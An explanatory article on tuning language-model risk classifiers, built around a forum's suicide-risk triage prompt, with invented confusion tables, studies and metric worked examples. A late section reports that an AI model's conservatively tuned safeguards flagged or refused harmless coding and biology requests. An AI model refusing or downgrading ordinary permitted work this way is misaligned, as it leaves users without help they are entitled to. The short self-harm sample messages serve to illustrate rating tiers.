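> Rate the danger to the writer or anyone else in this message as none, low, moderate or high. If a detail is missing, do not assume the worst about it. Choose none if the writer asks a practical question, shares news, jokes, or mentions death only as a figure of speech or a topic, such as a film ("This commute is killing me."). Choose low if the writer is sad, angry, lonely or worn out because of an everyday trouble, or is grieving a death ("Gran's funeral was today and I can't stop crying."). Between none and low, choose low if the writer is unhappy. Choose moderate if the writer wishes to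 be dead or gone, is afraid that someone will hurt them, or fears for a particular person's safety ("Since Gran's funeral I keep wishing I'd gone with her."). Between low and moderate, choose low if an everyday trouble explains the words. Choose high only if the message describes harm happening now, a plan with a time or a method, or a goodbye ("This is goodbye. Please look after the dog."). Copy the words that show this, and if there are none, choose a lower tier.

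The two funeral messages both mention a death and strong feeling, but only one contains a wish to be dead. The sentence about missing details addresses the problem in the Turkish hospital's prompt, where a blank heart rate could keep a patient out of the green category. Janiszewski and colleagues went further and had their model treat anything unmentioned as absent. That suits a nurse's notes, because a nurse asks about danger signs, but it suits a forum less well, because people who have a plan often don't mention it.

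The rule about doubt had raised the message about the landlord to moderate. The message is now rated low because trouble over the rent explains the words, so nobody reads it.

### Clinical definitions on 516 crisis posts

Krishnan and colleagues compared a moderation service with language models that were given clinical definitions of each tier. They collected posts by hand from r/SuicideWatch during one week in May 2026. A psychiatrist placed 127 in Indicator, 54 in Ideation, 123 in Behavior and 212 in Attempt. The researchers had favored posts that seemed to fit the tiers with fewer posts, so these proportions don't reflect how common each tier is on Reddit.

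The table gives two scores. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four tiers, so the small Ideation tier counts as much as Attempt. High-risk F1 measures only how well posts are sorted into the top two tiers or the bottom two. The first row is calculated from the tier sizes, for comparison.

| Method | Macro F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every post labeled Attempt | 0.146 | 0.787 |
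| OpenAI moderation, better version | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.498 | 0.855 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clinical prompt | 0.508 | 0.776 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Contextual" | 0.512 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Conservative" | 0.526 | 0.818 |

The OpenAI service separated the top two tiers from the bottom two slightly better than any model shown here, but it was poor at telling the four tiers apart. It put more than half of the Behavior posts in Attempt. Its score of 0.860 on the two-way split is also only modestly better than the 0.787 a program would get by flagging every post, since the top two tiers hold 65% of the posts.

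Several of the prompted models scored below that program, which means they missed many serious posts. GPT-4o must have put at least 18% of the Behavior and Attempt posts in the lower tiers, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones, so good definitions don't guarantee high recall. On this evidence, a service that only needs to identify posts in the top two tiers would have little reason to prefer most of these models to the program.

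The prompted models had their biggest advantage over the moderation service in the bottom tier, Indicator, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.79 and the service had about 0.41 at best. For Attempt, the service was slightly ahead (at least 0.71 against 0.68). The clinical prompt describes Indicator by what it contains, such as worry about a friend or a shared resource, and includes "My friend is suicidal, how to help?" as an example. The result is consistent with the argument for defining lower tiers by what they contain, although the service and the models differ in much more than their definitions.

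Ideation was the hardest tier for every method, and none scored an F1 above 0.32 on it. Passive thoughts of death are hard to distinguish from ordinary distress in a single post. One simple classifier trained on the posts got 57% of all labels right without ever assigning the Ideation label, an omission that lowers macro F1.

The three Gemini prompts use the same definitions. "Conservative" adds the rule about choosing the higher level, on the grounds that "clinical safety requires escalating under uncertainty rather than under-responding". This prompt scored better than the plain clinical prompt on all seven of the study's measures, though the difference in macro F1 could easily be chance. Gemini had been missing serious posts, so the rule moved its ratings in the right direction.

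Two careful prompt writers can set opposite criteria for the same phrase. The "Contextual" prompt lists what the model should look for: urgency, access to means, signs that something will happen soon, and protective factors such as support from friends. It counts "can't do this anymore" as a sign of imminence. The forum's message about the landlord contains almost the same words, so this prompt would push it toward a higher tier, while the everyday-trouble clause pushes it toward a lower one.

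With 32 labeled posts in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered the tiers better, and its average error fell from 0.53 tiers to 0.44. Having the model reason through the definitions before answering lowered its macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.44 on the Reddit posts, but raised accuracy from 72% to 77% on short sentences written by a clinician. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a model can drift away from the definitions when it reasons about a long, rambling post.

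The study has serious limits. The psychiatrist who assigned the reference labels also wrote the tiers and the prompt. He wrote the prompt before labeling any posts, so he couldn't fit it to the labels, but the two will probably still agree more than if different people had written them. Krishnan and colleagues also didn't test the same models with the tier names alone, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the definitions and how much from using a general language model.

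Every post came from a crisis forum, so the study can't measure how many ordinary posts each method would flag. The clinician's 405 sentences partly make up for this, since 180 of them don't mention suicide ("My shoes are tied"). On those sentences, the moderation service's high-risk F1 was 0.40 to 0.43, while the prompted models scored between 0.84 and 0.93. Flagging every sentence would have scored 0.50. Krishnan and colleagues say the service scored low because it over-rated the milder statements. Single clean sentences are much easier to rate than real posts, so scores on a forum would probably be lower.

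### Criteria that models apply consistently

A criterion is of little use if two models, or two runs of one model, apply it differently. Doshi tested this by having three older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) rate 1,200 chatbot answers to patients' questions for six kinds of risky language, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows how closely the models agreed about severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

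| Kind of language | Agreement | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 | A number with a unit, a frequency or a change of dose |
| Urgency of care | 0.66 | Words about timing, such as "immediately" or "can wait" |
| Drugs that must not be combined | 0.62 | Two named drugs and a warning against combining them |
| Treatment instructions | 0.53 | "Start", "stop" or a similar verb applied to a treatment |
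| Overconfident claims | 0.31 | A definite medical claim with no hedge nearby |
| High-alert drugs | 0.19 | A listed drug, mentioned in more than an informational way |

All six kinds, including the last two, had written anchors, with a definition, a detection rule and descriptions of several severity levels. The rule for overconfident claims also included a list of approved hedges, and the rule for high-alert drugs included a list of drugs.

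Doshi's explanation is that the first four depend on surface wording and the last two on clinical judgment. A judge can find "400 mg" in a sentence without knowing any medicine. Deciding whether a sentence about warfarin is background information or advice takes more interpretation, and the list of drugs doesn't help with that. Rarity may also have contributed, since agreement measures that correct for chance tend to be low for things that seldom occur.

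For the forum, this favors conditions such as "gives a time" over conditions such as "seems hopeless". The new prompt's weakest clause by this standard is "an everyday trouble explains the words", because it requires judging the writer's state of mind. However, agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since three judges can agree on a dose and all misjudge the danger. Doshi had not yet compared the ratings with clinicians' ratings.

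### The forum's messages under the new criteria

Suppose the forum runs the new prompt on the same 1,000 messages as before. These figures are also invented.

| Reference label | Model: none | Model: low | Model: moderate | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 75 | 13 | 2 | 700 |
| Low | 30 | 140 | 27 | 3 | 200 |
| Moderate | 1 | 11 | 43 | 15 | 70 |
| High | 0 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
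| Total | 641 | 227 | 88 | 44 | 1,000 |

The model now flags 30 of the 200 low messages instead of 110, and 15 of the 700 harmless ones instead of 90.

| | Old prompt | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 295 | 132 |
| Right flags | 95 | 87 |
| False alarms | 200 | 45 |
| Misses | 5 | 13 |
| Precision | 32% | 66% |
| Emergencies among messages rated high | 28 of 113 | 24 of 44 |

The new criteria remove 155 false alarms and add 8 misses, so they are better only if a miss does less harm than about 19 wasted reviews. The forum's working estimate was 20, which slightly favors the old prompt. However, this break-even ratio is based on very few messages. If another batch added 4 misses instead of 8, the ratio would be 39.

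That calculation treats all flags alike, although a high rating interrupts other work and a moderate one doesn't. The forum's earlier table accounts for this difference by listing the harm from each combination of tiers. By those figures, the new criteria are only slightly better. Their errors do as much harm as 688 unnecessary routine reviews, compared with 744 under the old prompt.

Staff time matters more. If staff can read only 150 messages from each batch, starting with those rated high, the old prompt would lead them to about 70 of the people who need a response. With the new criteria, they would read all 132 flagged messages and find 87. The old prompt finds more people only if staff can read more than about 250 messages per batch.

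The forum doesn't have to accept the extra misses, because the model now tells serious and harmless messages apart better. Recall has fallen from 95% to 87%, but the share of harmless messages flagged has fallen much further, from 22% to 5%. Signal detection theory measures this ability to tell them apart as d′, which has risen from about 2.4 to 2.8. Moving the cut-point alone could not have raised d′. The cut-point has also risen, from a criterion of −0.44 to +0.26.

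Staff can keep the better discrimination and lower the cut-point again. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, a recall of 95% would now come with about 117 false alarms instead of 200. The obvious place to make the change is the tie-break at the action line, which could read: "Between low and moderate, choose moderate if the words could also mean that the writer wants to die." The message about the landlord would go back into the queue, where it belonged under the earlier calculation. "This commute is killing me" would stay out, because an example in the criteria places it firmly in the none tier.

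### How refinement goes wrong

Staff who rewrite criteria to cut false alarms mostly read false alarms, so they write exclusions to fit them. Those exclusions also apply to serious messages with the same surface features. Of the 70 moderate messages, 12 are now below the action line, compared with 5 under the old prompt, and one emergency has also dropped below it. The everyday-trouble clause could account for most of these, since people who want to die often mention debt, a divorce or a bereavement. The exclusion for jokes could cause the same problem. Before adopting an exclusion, staff should test it on every serious message they have and read each one that moves to a lower tier.

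Criteria can also fit the test messages too closely. Suppose the missed emergency came from someone who was giving away a cat. Staff could add "rehoming a pet" to the high tier and catch that message, but then the model would also interrupt them whenever someone rehomed a pet because their new flat didn't allow animals. Because there are only 13 misses, a few additions like this would make recall on the test batch look almost perfect.

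In Tai and Li's results, part of the gain from editing a codebook disappeared on new documents. On the documents they used to find the problems, their edits raised F1 by 0.16 for "Other", the leftover category, and by 0.03 on average across all twelve categories. On documents they had set aside, "Other" still gained 0.11, but the average hardly moved.

Some errors shouldn't lead to new wording. Tai and Li read five to ten documents for each pattern of errors and changed an entry only if the same flaw in its wording explained most of them. The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but they didn't change that entry because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, and no definition could have matched both. The forum will face a similar problem if experts labeled its messages under the old definitions. Someone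 has to relabel the messages near any boundary that has moved, or correct answers will count as errors in the test.

Rewording a prompt without any reference labels is worse still. He et al. describe an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts without such labels. After four or more rounds, only 9 had improved the accuracy of the model's labels.

Wording that helps one model can hurt another. When Tai and Li rewrote an entry in the European codebook to fix errors by Google's Gemma, Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.04 and Llama's fell by 0.03. Their repair of "Other", developed on Llama, helped Gemma as well.

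## Adding a second check instead of more careful wording

With the new criteria, the forum's staff read 155 fewer false alarms but missed 8 more messages from people who needed a response. Staff could instead keep the old prompt, which flagged 295 messages, including 95 of the 100 serious ones, and have a model check those flags before anyone reads them. They could then use the first step to avoid misses and the second to remove false alarms.

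### How the two steps combine

A message reaches staff only if the first step flags it and the second step keeps the flag. Final recall is the first step's recall multiplied by the share of correct flags that the check keeps. If the old prompt catches 95% of serious messages and the check keeps 92% of those, final recall is about 87%. Even a perfect check could not raise it above 95%, because the other 5% of serious messages never reach the second step.

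False alarm rates multiply in the same way. The old prompt flagged 22% of harmless messages, so a second check that keeps a quarter of those flags would leave about 5.5%. Builders need to measure the second check's false alarm rate on flagged messages, not ordinary ones. Harmless messages that get flagged contain something that looks dangerous, so they are harder to clear than typical harmless messages.

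The design also saves money. In one of the systems that screen conversations with Claude, a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes only the ones it flags to a more accurate and expensive classifier. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can raise more false alarms because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

### A critic for 3,149 emails

Dunivin and colleagues tested a second check in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*. They used 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed how projects had done in their probationary period. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labeled each email "yes" or "no" for six kinds of argument, such as arguments about the health of a project's community or the work of its mentors. A "yes" corresponds to a flag.

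The first step did well in testing, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00 on 120 emails labeled by two experts. One of the researchers then audited 60 "yes" labels for each argument, drawn from the whole collection, and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the argument. For the argument about mentors, precision was 78% in the test and 47% in the audit. Judging by the published percentages, the test figure was based on only nine "yes" labels, which made it unreliable.

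All the false labels came from two kinds of mistake. In some, the model ignored part of the definition, for example by counting an email because its author was a mentor. In others, the email debated whether a criterion should matter without using it to judge the project. A second GPT-4o call received the email, the definition and the first call's reasons, and looked for these two mistakes. It checked only the "yes" labels, which were 15% of the total. The researchers used it for four of the six arguments, because the other two had few false labels to remove.

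An early version of this critic rejected too many labels. One email can contain several reasons for the same label, and the critic tended to reject the label if any of them was faulty. The researchers added a rule to reject a label only if none of the reasons was valid, and repeated the rule in the prompt, but the critic still sometimes broke it. The forum would need the same rule, since a message can contain both a joke about death and a real plan.

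The published percentages imply the following counts for the 60 audited labels per argument:

| Argument | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with Apache's culture | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mentors' engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Compliance with policy | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Technical and market value | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

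The critic removed 67 of 88 wrong labels and 12 of 152 correct ones, which raised precision from 63% to 87%. These figures may slightly overstate the critic's accuracy, because the researchers identified the typical mistakes from the same audited labels. The critic removed a quarter of the correct labels about mentors but none of those about policy.

The reported F1 gains range from 0.04 to 0.25, but the two largest are probably overstated. Combined with the reported shares of "yes" labels, they imply that recall rose for both arguments, which can't happen when a critic only removes labels. The likely cause is a small sample. The shares come from 150 random emails, where the critic removed only one or two labels for each of these arguments. In the audit, it removed 34 of the 60 labels about mentors. Applying the audit's proportions throughout reduces both gains to between 0.04 and 0.07. The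 improvement in precision is better supported.

In the audit, the critic removed between five and six wrong labels for each right one it removed. That ratio may suit a researcher counting arguments, but it would be too low for a service that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The forum's old prompt leaves a critic more false alarms to remove. At the audit's overall rates, a critic would remove about 20 of them for each serious message lost, leaving about 87 right flags and 48 false alarms.

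That is almost the same result as the new criteria gave (87 and 45), but the missed messages would be easier to find. The critic would reject about 160 flags, and roughly one in 20 of those would be serious, so staff could check a sample of the rejected flags. Under the new criteria, the 13 missed messages are among 868 that the model didn't flag.

Dunivin and colleagues suggest sampling the items the first step left unlabeled to check for misses. If misses are common, a second critic can re-read the unlabeled items and add a label wherever it finds at least one valid reason.

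### Looking up rules and past cases

A system can also look up relevant rules or similar past cases for each item and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Unlike a check on flagged items, this can reduce missed risks as well as false flags, because the model has more information when it first decides.

Sun and Zhang tried this on 1,500 items from a working moderation service in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026). They had over 105,000 short pieces of guidance, extracted from past labeled examples. A typical piece describes when it applies, what mistake models tend to make and what to do instead. For each new item, the system retrieved the ten most relevant pieces and gave them to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The last column of the table shows d′, the measure of how well a model separates risky items from harmless ones, which is calculated from the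 other two columns.

| Guidance added to the category list | Risky items caught | Harmless items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| Ten retrieved pieces | 98.8% | 7.1% | 3.7 |
| A short summary, the same for every item | 94.7% | 5.2% | 3.2 |
| Random pieces | 90.9% | 4.4% | 3.0 |

Retrieval cut the misses from about 40 to 11 and added about four false alarms. The short summary left d′, the measure of how well the model tells risky items from safe ones, unchanged. It only made the model less likely to flag items, much as an instruction to be less cautious might have done. Random guidance made the model even less likely to flag items and slightly worse at telling them apart, which suggests that retrieval helped because the guidance was relevant.

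False alarms rose slightly with retrieval, so it did not solve over-flagging here. The rise would matter more in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than 62% of items are risky. If 1% were risky, the same rates would mean about 22 extra false alarms for each additional risky item caught. More guidance also isn't always better. The share of items the model put in exactly the right category peaked at 82.1% with ten pieces of guidance and fell to 79.2% with thirty.

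Wong and Wong found that retrieval mainly reduced how often DeepSeek-V3 overrated the urgency of patients in a Hong Kong emergency department. They gave the model the definitions of the triage categories, with or without retrieved sections of the official guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000. With the five categories grouped into immediate, urgent and nonurgent, retrieval reduced over-triage from 68 of 236 patients to 30, while under-triage barely changed, from 4 to 3.

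However, retrieval changed which patients the model under-triaged. The reported precision and recall imply that the four without retrieval were all urgent patients whom the model called nonurgent, while the three with retrieval were all immediate patients whom it called urgent. At that hospital, urgent patients typically wait about half an hour and nonurgent patients about four hours, so it isn't obvious which error is worse. Both versions classified as immediate all 13 patients whose illness proved life-threatening.

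Guidelines helped most with the most critical category, and past cases helped most with the two middle categories, where triage depends more on judgment. But nurses had labeled the past cases during routine work, and nobody had checked the labels. If a department habitually rates some complaint as more urgent than it is, retrieved cases could lead the model to do the same.

### Scores with a threshold set afterwards

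If a model ranks messages sensibly but draws the action line in the wrong place, staff can ask it for a score instead of a tier and choose the line themselves. They need a sample of labeled messages to see how many serious ones fall in each range of scores. Suppose the forum does this for its batch of 1,000, with these invented results:

| Score | Messages | Serious | False alarms per serious message |
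|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 60 | 52 | 0.2 |
| 60–79 | 72 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 40–59 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| 20–39 | 150 | 4 | 37 |
| 0–19 | 638 | 1 | 637 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wasted review, the threshold should be 40. Staff would find 95 of the 100 serious messages and read 117 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 would add few serious messages, which is easy to miss because the overall rate would still look tolerable, at fewer than three false alarms per serious message. Staff can later move the threshold without rewriting the prompt, set a higher one for interrupting other work, and read the highest scores first when time is short.

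*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real example, a system that Anthropic uses to look for misuse. After each of Claude's responses, a short added instruction prompts the model to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how high a priority the conversation should have for human review. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of high-priority conversations, so the misses were concentrated in lower-priority cases. Because the stronger classifier served as the reference, a harmful conversation that both systems overlooked doesn't count as a miss.

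A threshold can't fix a poor ranking, such as GPT-5.4-mini's in Laubrock's pilot on recognizing AI-written messages. Scores can also shift when the provider updates the model, so staff would have to repeat the exercise with labeled messages.

### Asking a person when models disagree

Two models can label the same item, with a person deciding only when they disagree. Zhou and Li (2026) simulated this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 questions that patients had posted online. The possible labels were self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician and emergency care. Zhou and Li, who were not clinicians, settled the reference labels.

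Across five pairings of small or inexpensive models, the two models disagreed on between 32.0% and 42.7% of the questions, which would have gone to a person. When they agreed, their shared label was right only 54% to 60% of the time. The pair with the most accurate shared labels, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, agreed on 192 questions and got about 77 of them wrong, and even a perfect reviewer of the other 108 questions would not have caught those errors.

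When the two models agreed, their label was reliable for self-care but right only about a quarter of the time for urgent review. Most of the wrong "urgent" labels were probably too high, since 79% of the questions belonged in the two lower tiers. Disagreement exposes errors that only one model makes, but if both models over-rate the same messages, they will agree on the false alarms. Stronger models might agree on the right answer more often, but they could still share a bias.

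Zhou and Li suggest that a service might eventually accept self-care labels when the models agree, with regular audits, while a person reviews every urgent or emergency label. That would protect against shared misses only if the models rarely agreed on self-care for someone who needed help. It also would not reduce the number of urgent flags.

On the forum, sending a third or more of all messages to a person would create more reading than the old prompt's 295 flags did. Staff could limit the work by ignoring disagreements between "none" and "low", which don't affect whether anyone has to respond. They could also use disagreement only to decide which flags to check first.

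### Milder responses to a flag

The classifier will always raise some false alarms, but the service can make each one less harmful. Under the expected-cost rule, the service can act on weaker evidence if its response does less harm when the alarm is false and still helps when the danger is real.

Suppose the forum adds a question to its automatic reply to messages rated low, asking whether the writer is in danger, and puts anyone who says yes in the review queue. If an unnecessary question does a twentieth as much harm as a wasted review, and half the people whom staff would otherwise miss answer yes, the question is worth sending whenever the probability that a message needs a response is above 0.5%. In the forum's first batch, 3.4% of the messages rated low needed a response, which was enough to justify sending the question but not to justify having staff read them all.

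Anthropic used a milder response when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers looked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The service passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them, and told the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company tuned the classifiers "conservatively" (to flag readily) and that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

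Anthropic over-flagged on purpose to reduce the chance of missing a harmful request. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway. The margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that a newer cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

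According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests. Few of those tasks could have had a harmful purpose, but some may have fallen under the deliberately broad rules, which covered most of biology and chemistry. Developers who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal instead unless they had set up a fallback, so a wrong flag was worse for them. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

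In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. The company attributes the drop both to a boundary that lets more through and to a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests but gives no figure for misses, so outsiders can't judge how much each change contributed. The classifiers for a later model, Fable 5.1, also produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though Anthropic says they still triggered more readily than those for Opus 5.

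According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most flagged requests currently go to an Opus model, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. The service blocks a few kinds of request outright. Even switching, the mildest response, has drawbacks. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and a file or search result that the user didn't write can trigger a flag.

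People also need to know when a flag has affected them. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden limits on helping develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed this policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, but that choosing them had been "the wrong tradeoff". Someone who gets a worse answer without explanation can't report a false alarm and may conclude that the model is bad at the task, so the company would have trouble finding its errors.

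### Matching the remedy to the errors

| Error pattern | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms with a few recurring causes, and few misses | A second check on the flags | How many right flags it removes |
| Many false alarms and many misses | Retrieved rules and cases, or a better model | Whether misses have moved to a more serious tier |
| A sensible ranking with the action line in the wrong place | Scores with a threshold | Whether the threshold still works after a model update |
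| Many misses and few false alarms | A lower threshold, or a second look at unflagged items | How many false alarms each extra find costs |
| Two models that make different mistakes | A person to settle disagreements | Errors on which the models agree |
| False alarms that no method removes without losing real cases | A milder response | Whether it still helps people in danger |

The forum could combine these methods by retrieving past cases for its first step, setting a low threshold on the scores and then running a critic on the flags. But each further check that can only remove flags lowers recall. If recall starts at 95%, one check that keeps 92% of correct flags lowers it to 87%, and a second equally good check lowers it to 80%.

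## Measuring the trade-off on ordered tiers

Most of the remedies so far reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the forum's staff need to measure both. They have two sets of labels for the same 1,000 messages, one from the old prompt with its rule about doubt and one from the rewritten criteria. In each cell below, the first number is from the old prompt and the second is from the new criteria.

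| Reference label | Model: none | Model: low | Model: moderate | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420 / 610 | 190 / 75 | 70 / 13 | 20 / 2 | 700 |
| Low | 10 / 30 | 80 / 140 | 80 / 27 | 30 / 3 | 200 |
| Moderate | 0 / 1 | 5 / 11 | 30 / 43 | 35 / 15 | 70 |
| High | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 28 / 24 | 30 |

### Summaries of the whole table

Number the tiers from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Let r be a message's reference tier, m the model's tier and n the number of messages. Four common measures depend only on the differences between m and r:

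- Exact accuracy is the share of messages for which m = r.
- Accuracy within one tier is the share for which |m − r| is 0 or 1.
- Mean absolute error is Σ|m − r| / n, the average distance in tiers.
- Signed bias is Σ(m − r) / n, the same average with the direction kept.

With the old prompt, the model put 558 of the 1,000 messages in the correct tier and was off by one tier on 322, by two on 100 and by three on 20. Its mean absolute error is (322 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.582. Of those 582 tiers of error, 565 were upward and 17 downward, so the signed bias is +0.548.

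The next table adds two measures that need more explanation, and a program that labels every message "none".

| Measure | Old prompt | New criteria | Everything "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 55.8% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Within one tier | 88.0% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.582 | 0.205 | 0.430 |
| Signed bias | +0.548 | +0.105 | −0.430 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0 |
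| Macro F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| False alarms | 200 | 45 | 0 |
| Misses | 5 | 13 | 100 |

All six summary measures improved under the new criteria, but misses rose from 5 to 13, so the first six rows alone make the change look like it had no downside.

The last column is more worrying because a program that never finds anyone in danger beats the old prompt on exact accuracy, accuracy within one tier and mean absolute error, and its bias is closer to zero. A program that always gives the same answer can also beat language models on real data. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three language models scored chatbot replies that people had already rated. The models matched the human score between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time, while a program that always gave the same score matched it 60.0% of the time. Staff should calculate what such a program would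 score before they draw conclusions from a model's accuracy.

Mean absolute error can rank models differently from exact accuracy. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, had models rate how badly a later court decision had damaged a precedent, on five levels from "neutral citation" to "invalidated". Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right slightly more often than Qwen3 30B (70.3% against 69.5%), but its average error was larger (0.58 levels against 0.54). Mean absolute error also ignores the direction of a mistake, so rating an invalidated precedent as sound counts the same as the reverse, although a lawyer who relies on an invalidated precedent may lose the case. Demir and Canbaz also report the median error, which was zero for the best models. It is also zero for both of the forum's prompts, because each got more than half the messages exactly right, so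 it can't be used to compare them.

### Working out kappa

A model can match many reference labels by luck when most messages belong in one tier. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the model's disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing human graders, gives the quadratic weighted version as

κ = 1 − Σ w O / Σ w E, with w = (i − j)² / N²

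O is the number of items in a cell of the table, E is the number expected by chance, i and j are the two tiers, and N is the highest tier number. N² cancels because it appears in both sums, so the squared distance can serve as the weight.

To find E for a cell, multiply its row total by its column total and divide by n. The old prompt rated 113 messages high, and 700 of the 1,000 messages were harmless. If the model had handed out its labels at random, about 700 × 113 / 1,000 = 79 harmless messages would have been rated high. The actual number was 20. Doing this for all sixteen cells and grouping them by distance gives:

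| Distance in tiers | Weight | Observed | Expected by chance | Weight × observed | Weight × expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 558 | 372.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 322 | 347.5 | 322 | 347.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 188.4 | 400 | 753.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 92.0 | 180 | 828.0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 902 | 1,928.9 |

So κ = 1 − 902 / 1,928.9 = 0.53. For the new criteria, the sums are 253 and 1,264.9, so κ = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

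The result depends heavily on the weights. The old prompt's kappa is 0.30 with no partial credit for near misses, and 0.42 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the same effect for two raters who scored seven items. Their kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, enough to move it from the band conventionally called "moderate" to "substantial". Changing a single rating would have moved the quadratic figure by about 0.13. The raters had committed to quadratic weights before comparing their scores, which is good practice because it prevents them from choosing whichever weights give the highest kappa.

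Kappa also doesn't show whether a model over-flags or under-flags. If we swapped the rows and columns of the old prompt's table, the model would miss 200 serious messages and raise 5 false alarms, and kappa would still be 0.53.

An agreement score can miss a large bias in a model's grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53), because a correlation doesn't change when a grader adds or subtracts the same amount from every score. Their kappas did differ (0.38 and 0.25), but neither measure shows which model was harsh or by how much.

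Kappa also depends on the mix of tiers (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026). Suppose the new criteria kept the same error rates within each tier while the forum's traffic changed. Kappa would be 0.87 if the four tiers had equal numbers of messages, but 0.43 if 95% of messages were harmless, 4% low, 0.7% moderate and 0.3% high. This difference would come entirely from the mix, so kappas from different services aren't comparable unless their mixes of tiers are similar.

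Kappa is uninformative when nearly all scores are the same. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two such questions, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one and all 14 for the other. When every score is identical, the formula divides zero by zero, and *TripleGrader* shows the result as unavailable.

*Exposía* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving out the correction for chance and reporting one minus the average squared distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. This score is 0.90 for the old prompt, 0.97 for the new criteria, and 0.92 for the program that labels everything "none". It remains easy to interpret when one tier dominates, but it can be high even for labels assigned without looking at the items, which is the weakness kappa was meant to fix.

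### Counting errors at each boundary

Staff can see the trade-off by counting errors separately at each boundary between tiers. An item is too high at a boundary if it belongs below but the model puts it above, and too low if the model makes the opposite error.

| Boundary | Too high, old | Too high, new | Too low, old | Too low, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and low | 280 of 700 | 90 of 700 | 10 of 300 | 31 of 300 |
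| Low and moderate (action line) | 200 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Moderate and high | 85 of 970 | 20 of 970 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| All crossings | 565 | 155 | 17 | 50 |

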